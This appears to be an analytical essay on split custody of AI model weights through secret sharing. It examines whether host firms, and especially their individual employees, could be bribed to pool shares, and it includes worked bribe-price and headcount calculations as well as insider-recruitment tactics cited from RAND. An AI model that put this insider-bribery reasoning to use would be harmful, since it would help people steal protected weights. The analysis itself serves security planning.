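# Firm and employee incentives in the split custody of AI model weights

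## How model weights are split among firms, and who inside a firm can reach a share

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers often serve their models from cloud companies' machines, which puts the weights on hardware the developer does not control. Split custody is a proposed remedy in which the developer uses a cryptographic technique called secret sharing to turn the weights into several pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different host firm. Each host firm stores its share and computes with it on the developer's behalf. No host firm can rebuild the weights alone, but enough of them together can, so the protection depends on the firms keeping their shares apart. People usually expect them to do so because each firm has too much to lose otherwise. But firms act through employees, whose incentives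 differ from the firm's.

An owner has reason to want a host that cannot read the weights, because a rival with a copy avoids the cost of training and a thief can run the model without the owner's monitoring or usage rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and a model developer, adds that the host may also want this arrangement because it can reassure customers. For models with dangerous capabilities, the white paper points to the top two of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which concern theft by state-sponsored groups and the most capable governments. At those levels, an owner may even want to prevent its own staff from accessing the weights.

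Ordinary computing makes it hard to keep a model's weights split among firms, because the machine running the model has to multiply the user's input by the actual weights, layer after layer. Secret sharing lets machines do this multiplication together while each holds only a share of the weights.

### Splitting a number in two

Suppose a weight is the digit 7. The owner works modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of any result, and draws the first share at random from 0 to 9. Say the draw is 4. The second share must then be 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. Host A gets the 4 and host B gets the 3. If the draw had been 9, the second share would have been 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7.

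Host A cannot use its share, 4, to narrow down the secret. If B's share is 0, the secret is 4, if B's share is 1, the secret is 5, and so on through all ten digits, which are equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the 4 was chosen at random.

Real systems do the same with bigger numbers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, rounds each decimal value to a whole number x on a fixed scale, then splits it into two shares, x₀ and x₁, so that x = x₀ + x₁ mod 2ⁿ. Every weight gets its own random split.

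Each share is therefore as large as the secret, and in practice it can be larger. Llama 2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With the 64-bit numbers common in this kind of computation, each share would take up 560 gigabytes, and each share of a trillion-parameter model would take up 8 terabytes. Copying 8 terabytes is slow, but the copy still fits on a single large drive. An owner can shrink one of the two shares by generating it from a short random seed, but then anyone who copies the seed can regenerate that share.

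Additive sharing needs every share to rebuild the weights, so one failed host stops the service. Threshold sharing needs only a set number of shares. In the definition given in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024), the owner (the "dealer" in cryptography) makes n shares and picks a threshold t. Any t shares rebuild the secret, and any t − 1 give no information about it. In the classic construction for a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each host gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. An owner who moves from two hosts, both needed, to two-of-three can lose one host and keep running, but three pairs of firms can then rebuild the weights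 instead of one.

### Computing on shares, and what it costs

The hosts can do some arithmetic without contacting each other. To double the shared 7, host A doubles its share from 4 to 8, and host B doubles its share from 3 to 6. The new shares add up to 14, which ends in 4, as does 2 × 7. The hosts can multiply by any publicly known number in the same way.

Multiplying two secret numbers, such as a hidden weight and a hidden user input, takes messages back and forth. Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026), in *LRD-MPC*, consider a model owner who splits weights across several cloud machines, and they describe the standard method. Before any request arrives, the hosts receive shares of three random numbers a, b and c, where c = a × b. To multiply a weight x by an input y, they reveal to each other only the differences x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. Then

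x·y = c + (x − a)·b + a·(y − b) + (x − a)·(y − b).

Every term on the right is either public or a public number times a value the hosts already hold in shares, so each host can work out its own share of the answer. With x = 7, y = 2, a = 5, b = 9 and c = 5 (the last digit of 45), the differences are 2 and 3, and the sum is 5 + 18 + 15 + 6 = 44, which ends in 4, as 7 × 2 = 14 does.

Tang and colleagues put the extra work at about twice the usual number of multiplications for a three-host protocol and three times for the general one. The messages between hosts slow the computation more. Each matrix multiplication needs a round of them, and so does the step that trims the result back to its proper length. Between Southern California and Seattle, they measured a network delay of almost 35 milliseconds. For a model 80 layers deep, with a single round per layer, waiting alone would take nearly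 three seconds per token (a word or part of a word), and real protocols need many more rounds. Their improvements bring gains of up to 33 percent, which doesn't change the order of magnitude.

Measured speeds are even worse. Zhou, Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey of 120 studies on the security of AI services, *From Models to Services*, reports that PUMA, the first such protocol tried on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token with three hosts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about eight minutes for another protocol, BumbleBee, on ordinary processors. By comparison, it cites an overhead below 7 percent for confidential computing, which instead runs the model inside protected hardware.

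### The non-collusion assumption

The arithmetic gives no protection against hosts that pool their shares. Every scheme of this type therefore assumes that the holders of enough shares to rebuild the secret will not combine them. Cryptographers mostly treat this non-collusion assumption as a premise of their proofs. Ma and colleagues, for example, assume that an adversary corrupts at most one of the two parties, and that the corrupted party still follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

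Li and Zhang (2026), in *Silent Guardians*, give a reason to believe the assumption that the servers will not collude. Their protocol runs decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, on two servers and hides both the model and the input. It can detect cheating by one server, but it cannot withstand collusion between the two. They suggest using independent cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, "making collusion unlikely in practice". They support the assumption only with that clause, which concerns companies rather than their employees.

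The parties' independence also depends on how the owner sets them up. In Tang and colleagues' design, each party is a virtual machine in the cloud. Two virtual machines rented from the same provider would meet the mathematical requirements, but the same administrators could reach both shares.

A breach would be hard to see, because copying a share does not remove it. If one person copies host A's share, another copies host B's, and somebody adds the two together on a machine elsewhere, the service runs as before and the model owner observes nothing. Dziembowski and colleagues write that security "completely collapses" when t shareholders pool their shares, and that the dealer cannot detect this without seeing the channel between them. The colluders can even extract only what they want without showing each other their shares, by running a joint computation on them with the same methods that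 honest hosts use to serve the model.

The paper offers a way to make collusion provable, but it excludes the case in which a single adversary controls t shareholders, which it describes as impossible to secure. An outside buyer who paid one employee at each host would come close to that case.

### What runs this way today

A prominent recent use of the non-collusion assumption protects users' queries rather than model weights. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) present a protocol that lets someone with a weak device query a large model privately. It uses two servers, and neither learns anything about the queries as long as the two don't collude, even if either one misbehaves. The user can check the answer against information that the model owner publishes alongside the weights. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than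 SIGMA, the earlier standard for private inference, and a user of Llama 2-70B needs 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), whose rival system *Maverick* needs only one server, count the reliance on two non-colluding servers as a drawback. They add that the checking step needs a trusted setup party, which must not collude with the server either.

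The protocol hides the user's queries but not the weights, which anyone can download. If the servers colluded, they would expose a user's queries, but an insider would have no secret model to sell. Public weights probably also explain much of the speed, since each server can multiply its share of the input by a public number without the other's help. Ma and colleagues likewise treat the model as public unless stated otherwise. Fast two-server results are therefore weak evidence of how fast a model would run if its weights were secret and split into shares.

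No frontier model appears to run in secret-shared form. The lack of any announcement is limited evidence, since a firm could deploy one privately, but a survey by Zhou and colleagues provides better evidence. Of the eight cryptographic inference protocols they examined, none had been tested on a production service and only two had reached 7 billion weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The survey's literature search ended in June 2026 and was not exhaustive, but a jump to models of that size since then would probably have drawn notice.

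Developers commonly place the whole model with a cloud firm. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, its Bedrock service deploys each developer's models in a separate account inside AWS, and developers cannot access those accounts. AWS documentation lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview among the models offered. OpenAI arrived on Google Cloud in October and now sells through all three major US clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

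Each additional cloud that hosts a complete copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them. If three firms each run a complete copy, a thief needs to succeed at only one of them, while under two-of-two sharing the thief has to succeed at both firms. If the speed problem is ever solved, split custody would therefore fairly easily improve on the security of hosting whole weights, even if the assumption that the firms won't collude is shaky.

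Whole models are also moving into other companies' buildings. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on December 2 that customers can run Claude, Anthropic's model, in their own data centres. The customer supplies space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, with what it calls "Zero Operator Access" to the chips. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models on offer, and Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. People with physical access to the hardware may now work for a firm other than Anthropic or AWS.

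### The people behind a share

A firm's share is a set of files on drives, normally encrypted, with the key in a separate key-management system. The share is also readable in a machine's memory whenever the host computes with it, unless protected hardware prevents this. Different jobs give people access to different parts of this setup. The table pairs the routes to a share that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss with the jobs that would usually go with them, though firms divide the work differently.

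| Role | What the job may bring within reach |
|---|---|
| Storage administrators | The files that contain the share, and their backups. An encrypted copy is useless without the key. |
| Key managers | The key, or the policy that decides which programs may use it. |
| Operators of the serving software | The share in memory during computation, and the code that handles it there. |
| Cloud administrators | The controls for duplicating or reconfiguring machines, including their security settings. |
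| Data-centre staff | The servers, drives and cables themselves. |
| Contractors | Any of the above, while another company employs them. |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even if a provider bars its operators from logging in to a customer's machines, its administrators may still be able to duplicate those machines or change their security policy. Careless backups can also defeat the other protections. Outsiders have trouble checking a provider's promises about its staff, although AWS had a third party examine the relevant part of its system.

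How many people it would take to leak the weights depends on these details. A storage administrator with access to the files might need help from a key manager with access to the key, while an operator of the serving software might be able to leak a share alone. In a badly arranged two-host scheme, one person at each firm could therefore be enough. Any of these people would be an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who could use authorised access to leak a share.

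A firm and its employees make separate decisions and have different incentives. The firm's managers decide whether to honour its hosting contract. The firm collects fees if it does, and risks lawsuits and the loss of customers and reputation if it does not. An employee decides whether to copy a file, and would keep the whole of any bribe but risk losing a job and unvested stock, as well as facing fines and perhaps prison. The non-collusion assumption has to hold for both firms and employees, because anyone who combines two shares can rebuild the weights, with or without a firm's approval. Even if AWS and Azure each kept every promise in their contracts, one employee from each could still take the weights by combining their shares.

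## The case for treating each host firm as a single player

Employees handle the shares, but a defender of split custody can still argue that the firm is the right unit to analyse. The firm chooses, pays and monitors its employees, and it stands to lose heavily if its share leaks. On this view a dishonest employee is one more business risk, and a well-run firm will spend on controlling that risk in proportion to the potential loss. An analyst can then use a firm-level model, a game-theoretic model that treats each host firm as one player with one set of payoffs.

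### When honesty pays for a firm

Suppose host A is considering whether to pool its share with host B's. Let G be what A would gain. Let L be what A would lose if caught, including damages, fines and the future profits from customers who leave. Let q be the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers the leak and traces it to A. If that happens, A also forfeits the gain. Compared with staying honest, colluding is worth on average

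(1 − q)G − qL,

so A does best by staying honest when

(1 − q)G < qL.

Economists call an arrangement incentive-compatible when a party does best for itself by keeping to the rules, and this inequality is the test for a host firm. It implies that colluding becomes the firm's better option once G exceeds L × q/(1 − q).

If q = 0.5 and the firm's loss L is $20 billion, its price is also $20 billion, because q/(1 − q) is 1. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for a firm hosting part of a frontier model. The price falls to about $2.2 billion at q = 0.1 and about $200 million at q = 0.01. If A could keep its gain even when caught, instead of forfeiting it, the price at q = 0.5 would be $10 billion.

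Still, these are large sums, and under two-of-two sharing both firms would have to gain from colluding. With the first set of numbers, collusion would have to bring in more than $40 billion in total. A buyer with that much money could probably train a comparable model instead. Corporate collusion is also hard to keep secret, because executives at two companies would have to approve it, engineers would have to carry it out, and any of them could report it. If the firm is the one deciding, the non-collusion assumption looks fairly safe.

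### The same unit in game-theoretic cryptography

Cryptographers who study incentives usually also treat each party as a single player. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that all participants are rational, instead of following the usual division into good and bad. Each party in the model is an "agent" who holds one share of the secret, and its payoff depends only on which agents learn the secret. Each agent most wants to learn the secret itself, and after that wants as few others as possible to learn it.

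They wanted the agents to pool their shares, which is the opposite of the aim in custody. They found that rational agents won't do so if the rules just tell everyone to broadcast at once. If enough of the others send their shares, an agent can rebuild the secret without sending its own. If too few do, sending its own share doesn't help it and may let another agent rebuild the secret. The same problem defeats every procedure with a known time limit, and with two-of-two sharing it also defeats procedures without one.

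This mildly favors split custody, because two rival hosts who each wanted the only copy of the weights would have trouble arranging a swap. But real firms can pay each other and sign enforceable agreements, which the agents in this model cannot do.

For three agents, Halpern and Teague got around the problem with coin tosses. In the simplest version, each agent tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. Everyone then reveals the coins, and the game ends if somebody cheated. An agent who tosses heads but withholds its share has a 1/4 chance that both of the others tossed heads, in which case it alone learns the secret. Otherwise the others notice, and nobody learns it. Write G for what the agent gains from being the only one to know, compared with everyone knowing, and L for what it loses if nobody ever knows. Cheating then fails to pay when

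¼G < ¾L,

which is the firm's honesty condition with q = 0.75.

In the simple version of the protocol, an agent who tosses tails can learn the secret from two others who toss heads. The repaired version prevents this and lets the designer choose how often the coins land heads. If they land heads 10 percent of the time, a cheat gets away with it about 1.2 percent of the time, but the protocol takes 5,000 rounds on average. A model owner can't set the chance of catching a cloud company in this way.

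*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) models each cloud company as a single player. A client pays two clouds to run the same task and compares their answers, but the clouds could agree on the same made-up answer to avoid the cost of computing. Each cloud's payoff is its fee minus its computing cost, plus or minus any deposits and bribes. Dong and colleagues argue that this is a realistic model of corporate behaviour because a provider is more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a client for no reason.

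Their solution is a series of contracts. In an invented example, each cloud receives a $10 fee, spends $6 on computing and posts a $40 deposit. If the clouds' answers differ, a trusted third party charges $25 to redo the task. Two honest clouds earn $4 each, and two colluding clouds earn $10 each. But if one cloud breaks the deal and computes the right answer, it collects the other's deposit minus the $25 charge and earns $19 in total, while the other loses $40. Each cloud knows the other would earn more by betraying it, so neither cheats. The contract works whenever the deposit is larger than the computing cost and the third party's charge combined.

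The clouds can respond with a secret contract. Say the ringleader pays its partner a $3 bribe, and each deposits another $60 that it forfeits if it defects. Collusion is then profitable again, earning the ringleader $7 and the partner $13. The client can counter this by promising immunity and a reward to the first cloud that reports a plot. The partner can now sign the secret contract, carry out its part, report the plot and end up with $22, while the ringleader loses $43. A rational cloud foresees this, so it never proposes the plot.

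A model owner could use the reward for reporting, which would make it risky for one host to approach another. The deposits are harder to use because they depend on a third party who can redo the task and spot a wrong answer, and a host that has copied its share still gives right answers. Dong and colleagues address only whether results are correct, not confidentiality. They also leave out bribes from the client's rivals, though they suggest that a larger deposit could offset such bribes. A larger deposit raises L for the cloud company, but the company's employees have not posted a deposit themselves.

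Both papers treat the holder of each share as a single player, but neither gives a reason to think that a firm's staff will act on the firm's payoffs. Economists who study legal liability have such a reason.

### Why it might not matter who pays the penalty

Newman and Wright (1990), in *Strict Liability in a Principal-Agent Model*, point out that earlier studies of accident law had mostly modelled the firm as a single individual. This simplification is harmless if everyone in the firm wants the same thing. According to the equivalence principle, it can be harmless even when they don't, because the firm and the employee can use their contract to move a penalty from one to the other.

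An early version of this argument appears in Kornhauser's 1982 article on enterprise and personal liability. Sykes sets out the reasoning in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). Suppose an employee harms an outsider and is rich enough to pay any judgment in full. If courts make the firm pay, the employee can agree in advance to reimburse it. If courts make the employee pay, the firm can agree in advance to cover some or all of the bill. The two can reach the same divisions of the cost under either rule, so they should settle on the same one as long as contracting is cheap.

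Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) worked this out for government fines in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*. In an example with invented numbers, an employee who could earn $100,000 elsewhere manages a firm's waste. Careless work has a 10 percent chance of causing $40,000 of damage to the neighbours, and careful work has a 2 percent chance. Being careful takes effort that the employee values at $1,000.

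Suppose first that the state fines the employee $40,000 for any damage. Taking care cuts the expected fine by $3,200, from $4,000 to $800, and requires effort that the employee values at $1,000, so the employee takes care. The employee needs at least $101,800 to accept the job, which covers the $100,000 outside wage, $1,000 for the effort and $800 in expected fines.

Suppose the state fines the firm instead. The firm can offer the same $101,800 but deduct $40,000 if damage occurs. The employee faces the same choice and again takes care. The firm's average cost is $101,800 either way, because the deductions cover the fines. The firm only needs to know that damage occurred and whose work caused it, so it doesn't have to watch the employee at work.

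Segerson and Tietenberg show that a fine equal to the damage produces the ideal amount of care whether it falls on the firm alone or on the employee alone. Fining both for the full amount would produce too much care. This result assumes that neither party minds risk, but Newman and Wright reach a similar result for an employee who dislikes risk and whose effort the firm cannot see. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes still writes a contract that produces the best level of care anyone could achieve with the same information. Their model sets no minimum on what the employee can be left with after an accident.

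If this carried over to split custody, with a leaked share in place of the spilled waste, a host firm facing a $20 billion loss would write that loss into its employees' contracts. An employee offered a bribe would then weigh it much as the firm would, so the analyst could treat each firm as a single player and leave employees out without getting a different answer.

The principle itself is weaker than that, however. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey 2026) states it formally. A regulator sets a total fine F and puts a share α of it on the employee. The employee's incentive to take care is the gap between pay without an accident and pay with one, plus the personal fine αF. If the regulator raises α, the firm narrows the pay gap by as much as the personal fine grows, so the level of care doesn't change. As a result, the firm's problem doesn't depend on α.

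But in that model the employee has limited savings, and the firm has to make sure that the employee can always pay. If the savings are small enough, the employee takes less care than is ideal, no matter how the regulator divides the fine. So even when the choice of whom to fine makes no difference, the employee may take less care than the firm would like. Treating the firm as a single player requires the stronger result, in which the employee bears the whole loss.

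### What a large loss can buy

A firm that cannot make its staff bear its whole loss from a leak can still spend money to prevent one. Suppose better security would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. With L at $20 billion and q at 0.5, that would save the firm $10 million a year on average. If 50 people can reach the share, the firm could spend up to $200,000 a year on each of them, through higher pay, background checks or closer monitoring, before the spending exceeded the savings.

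Monitoring is especially cost-effective. Sykes explains that when a firm can cheaply observe its employees, it can tell them how to behave and dismiss anyone who disobeys, without waiting for harm to occur. The penalty can then be modest because it is nearly certain. For example, a host could forbid staff to copy a share to an outside machine, and could check the logs every day. An employee tempted by a small convenience would obey the rule to keep the job, even though losing a job is trivial compared with $20 billion.

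The firm is also often better placed than anyone else to do this. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, surveys the reasons for making firms pay for what their employees do. Firms may know more about the risks than their employees do, they can reorganise the work to reduce those risks, and they may judge an employee's conduct more accurately than a court would. He also describes what Kornhauser called the problem of multiple agents, in which an outsider may be sure that somebody inside a firm caused a harm but be unable to find out who. If the firm has to pay regardless, it has a reason to find the person or, if it can't, to train and screen its staff more carefully.

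For a model owner, perhaps the most practical argument for focusing on the firm is that the owner doesn't have to model the firm's employees. The owner signs a contract with the host and doesn't know the names of its storage administrators, but a large penalty in that contract gives the host a reason to work out which employees are risky and what to do about them.

Kraakman's survey includes an argument by Arlen that a firm may monitor too little if what it finds can be used against it. A host doesn't want its share to leak, but if it does leak, the host doesn't want the leak traced back to it. Detailed logs help prevent leaks but also make them easier to trace. The honesty condition treats q as fixed, whereas a real host partly chooses it. The owner can correct for this by requiring logging and reporting in the contract, with a separate penalty for neglecting them.

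### What the argument takes for granted

Segerson and Tietenberg list the conditions under which fining the firm and fining the employee are interchangeable. The firm must be able to tie pay to the employee's conduct or its results, and vary that pay as much as it needs to. Pay must also respond to the firm's decisions, so that the employee can demand more for a riskier job. The fine must be the right size, and both parties must have enough money to pay it. The argument rests on three premises when applied to a leaked share that has a buyer.

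The firm has to be able to trace the leak to a particular employee. In the waste example, it could not have deducted $40,000 from the person responsible without knowing who that was. It would also need to know this to dismiss or sue an employee.

The employee has to be able to pay the penalty. Economists call a person judgment-proof if a penalty exceeds their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that an employee takes too little care when the harm is larger than any penalty the firm can impose.

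Finally, the firm has to match or deter offers from outside. The liability models don't include a buyer. The waste manager's only reason to be careless was to save $1,000 worth of effort. Halpern and Teague's agents have no money to offer, and Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude outside bribes. A host with $20 billion at risk would outbid someone who offered one of its administrators $5 million, if it knew about the offer. If it didn't, it would have to pay all 50 people with access enough to make them turn down such an offer, or threaten punishment severe enough to deter them from accepting it.

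## The case that the employee is the weak point

A host firm with $20 billion at risk would be foolish to sell its share for $5 million. But $5 million may be more than one of its administrators would save in a career, and a buyer gets the same file from either seller. The buyer doesn't have to meet the firm's price if an employee will sell for less.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how thieves might steal a model, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed widely about how feasible it is to bribe, threaten or plant an employee, so an owner can't use their agreement to estimate what it would cost to buy an employee's share.

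### The price of one employee

The firm's honesty condition needs only small changes to fit a person. Let B be the bribe. Let S be the employee's stake, which is everything the employee would lose if caught: pay above the next-best job, unvested stock, fines, and the cost of prison put in money. Let q be the chance that someone discovers the leak and traces it to this employee, who then forfeits the bribe as well. Leaking is worth on average

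(1 − q)B − qS.

Most people would also dislike betraying an employer, or worry about what the buyer might do with the weights. Let c be this moral cost in money, meaning the smallest sum that would tempt the employee if there were no chance of getting caught. The employee leaks when

(1 − q)B − qS > c.

Solving for B gives the bribe price, the smallest payment at which this employee would leak:

B = (c + qS)/(1 − q).

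Suppose q is 0.5, S is $6 million and c is $1 million. These numbers are illustrative, like the firm's $20 billion. The employee's expected loss from getting caught is $3 million, so with the moral cost added, the bribe has to be worth $4 million on average. Since the employee keeps it only half the time, the price is $8 million. The firm's price is 2,500 times as high. Bribing one employee at each of two hosts would cost $16 million in total, while the two firms would want more than $40 billion.

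The gap remains large at other detection probabilities, with the same illustrative stakes:

| Detection probability | Employee's price | Firm's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.1 million | $200 million |
| 0.1 | $1.8 million | $2.2 billion |
| 0.5 | $8 million | $20 billion |
| 0.9 | $64 million | $180 billion |

The true gap could be wider, because investigators may trace a leak to a host without working out which employee was responsible. If q were 0.5 for the firm but 0.1 for the employee, the prices would be $20 billion and $1.8 million. However, a share is awkward to smuggle out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a person can pass on some of a developer's know-how in a brief conversation. Someone selling a share has to copy a file that may be terabytes in size, which gives the host a chance to notice.

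A buyer who could afford to bribe two firms could probably train a comparable model instead, but that objection is much weaker at a price of $16 million. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed.

A host can raise the bribe price by raising the employee's stake. At q = 0.5, each extra $1 million of stake adds $1 million to the price, so a price of $200 million would require a stake of $198 million, and few employees have that much to lose.

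### Why the two firms don't have to agree

The usual reasons for expecting two hosts not to collude concern deals between the companies themselves. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on data split between two cloud providers, gives a typical one. If one provider revealed its shares to the other, the recipient would have evidence of a data leak, which it could use to penalise its rival under privacy law and then take its customers. That is a good reason for Amazon not to send its share to Microsoft. But a buyer could pay one person at each company for the shares without giving either company this evidence.

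The bribes in firm-level models are also small. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) describes a protocol that pays people for letting others compare data with theirs, and it uses a bribery contract like the one Dong and colleagues analysed. The ringleader gains only the computing it avoids, so it will never offer a bribe as large as its computing cost. But a buyer of stolen weights can offer anything up to what the model is worth to it.

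Li and Zhang suggest two ways to make collusion less likely. Their protocol needs no messages between the servers, and the owner could add penalties that make collusion irrational for each server. Both measures do little to stop a bribed administrator, who sends a file to the buyer and may not know who holds the other share.

*P²RAG* (2026), a two-server system for searching private documents, repeats an argument that Microsoft researchers made in 2011. They cited conflicting business interests and also pointed out that attackers who break into different systems independently may be unable to coordinate. That difficulty is plausible for two thieves who have never met, but a single buyer with an informant at each host avoids it because both informants deliver to the buyer.

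The buyer needs shares that fit together, and the owner can make a matching set harder to collect by changing the shares regularly. Take the digit 7 again, split into 4 and 3. If the hosts add 5 to the first share and subtract 5 from the second, the new shares are 9 and 8, which add up to 17, so the last digit is still 7. But an old 4 and a new 8 add up to 12, so the last digit is 2. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) uses a related idea for models whose sections are spread among many participants. Random transformations periodically change the sections, so that sections from different periods don't work together.

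Refreshing the shares makes old backups useless, along with any copies that former employees took. It also means the buyer needs a willing person at each host during the same period between refreshes. But if both people still work there, the buyer can ask them to copy their shares on the same day, so refreshing does little to raise the price of a current share.

### How many people could say yes

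Many employees would turn down $8 million, and some would turn down any sum. The buyer needs only one who would accept, so the number of people with access matters a great deal.

Suppose, again for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 percent chance of accepting the buyer's offer, independently of the others. At a host with 50 such people, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. The chance that two such hosts both have a willing employee is 39.5 percent squared, or 15.6 percent. With five people at each host, the chances fall to 4.9 percent for one host and 0.24 percent for both, so cutting access tenfold makes the two-host chance 65 times smaller.

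Adding a spare host increases the risk. If any two of three hosts can rebuild the weights and each has 50 people with access, the chance that at least two hosts have a willing employee is 34.5 percent, which is almost as high as the risk when a single host holds the whole model.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, made a similar calculation in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo doubted that any head of a leading AI company has 50 employees they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds. Nevo called the estimate simplistic, and the 98 percent figure is a guess rather than a measured rate.

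Nevo also said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that training a language model takes many teams, and that many of their members end up with access. A host that only stores a share and computes with it has no researchers who need to study the weights. It could probably manage with far fewer people than a developer, so five may be closer than 50 to what a careful host could achieve.

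The people with access also have different prices. At q = 0.5, a contractor with a stake of $500,000 and a moral cost of $500,000 would have a price of $1.5 million. Even if the other 49 people with access would each want $8 million, the host's share would still cost $1.5 million, and giving those 49 more stock would not raise that figure.

Cryptographers have usually ignored such differences. Garay, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Resource-based Corruptions and the Combinatorics of Hidden Diversity*, observe that earlier work treated corrupting a party as a single step that takes the same resources for every party. In their model, the resources an attacker must spend vary between parties. For an organisation, one measure they mention is the money a corrupt employee would demand.

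They found that this variation helps the defender only if the attacker can't see it. They describe the attack as a game in which the attacker has a supply of balls and has to fill a certain fraction of buckets of different sizes. An attacker who knows which buckets are small fills only those, while one who knows the sizes but not which bucket is which will waste balls on large buckets. With enough buckets of suitable sizes, the defender can make the uninformed attacker need any chosen multiple of the balls that a fully informed attacker would need.

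A host doesn't get the same benefit from hiding which of its employees are cheap to bribe. With two-of-two sharing, the buyer has to corrupt both hosts, so it can't waste money on a host it didn't need. Inside a host, the buyer can offer payment on delivery, so it loses no money on an employee who refuses, whereas the attacker in the balls-and-buckets model loses any balls it puts in a bucket it doesn't fill. The buyer's risk in approaching the wrong person is that the person may tell somebody.

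### When people report the offer

This is the best reply to the headcount calculation. One willing employee among 50 is little use to a buyer if the first three employees they approach report them to the security team.

Suppose the buyer approaches people one at a time. Each person accepts with chance a, reports the offer with chance r, or refuses and keeps quiet. The attempt ends at the first acceptance or report. Let P be the buyer's chance of success at a host with a very large staff. The buyer either succeeds with the first person or, after a quiet refusal, is back where it started, so

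P = a + (1 − a − r)P,

which gives P = a/(a + r). With a at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, the buyer succeeds 4.8 percent of the time. If r is only 1 percent, the buyer succeeds half the time. Real hosts have a limited number of people to approach, which lowers some of these figures:

| Chance that each person reports | 5 people | 50 people | Very large staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
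| 1 percent | 4.8% | 31.8% | 50% |
| Never | 4.9% | 39.5% | 100% |

The number of people with access hardly matters when employees often report a buyer's approaches, because the attempt usually ends after a few of them. If reporting is rare, cutting that number provides most of the protection. For two hosts with 50 people each, the buyer's chance of getting both shares is about 0.2 percent if the reporting rate r is 20 percent, and about 10 percent if r is 1 percent.

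A host can try to raise r by paying for reports, much as the client in Dong and colleagues' contract rewards the first cloud to confess. A reward also makes the bribe less attractive, since an employee who takes the bribe gives up the reward. For the $8 million employee described earlier, a $1 million reward would raise the bribe price to $10 million. The host would have to guard against employees inventing offers, but it would pay only when somebody reported one.

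The calculation favors the defender too much because it assumes that a report ends the attempt. RAND points out that a buyer can pose as somebody else, so a report may not identify the buyer, who could then try a different employee with a different story. If reports never stopped the buyer, it could approach all 50 people, and its chance of success would return to 39.5 percent. A report at one host might not alert the other, because the hosts may be competitors that don't usually share such news. The model owner could require them by contract to share it.

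A skilled buyer would choose carefully whom to approach. According to RAND, such operations often begin with a search for people with access who are vulnerable or influential in some way, and the buyer may disguise the payment as a fee for something innocent, such as trying out a new product. Nevo described a slower method, in which the recruiter asks for small favours that break minor rules, then threatens to expose them when making a serious request. All of this raises a and lowers r for the people the buyer approaches.

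The evidence on reporting is only indirect. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which draws lessons for nuclear security from failures in many fields, cites research suggesting that people underreport warning signs about colleagues. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand, and their organisations had ignored the signs. But the study covered only completed attacks, so it leaves out any that a report prevented. This evidence also concerns suspicions about other people, whereas an employee who gets an explicit offer of $8 million has much less doubt about what is going on. The guide gives no rate at which people report such offers.

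### When the hosts are not independent

Squaring 39.5 percent to get 15.6 percent assumes that the chance of finding a willing person at host B is the same whether or not the buyer finds one at host A. The reassuring 0.24 percent for hosts with five people each depends on the same assumption, and would be off by a larger factor if the assumption is wrong.

If the same contractor is one of the five people at each host, that contractor could leak both shares alone. The chance that the buyer can get both shares then rises from 0.24 percent to 1.15 percent, almost five times as high. With 50 people at each host and five of them in common, the chance rises only from 15.6 to 17.5 percent. A shared supplier therefore raises the risk by a larger factor when the hosts give fewer people access.

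Large companies share suppliers. RAND describes how a hacking group reached 366 companies in 2022 by breaching Okta, a firm that manages logins for other businesses. The hackers got into Okta through one of its vendors. Two hosts that compete for customers may still use the same login service, and a bribed employee of that service might be able to help an attacker steal both shares of the weights.

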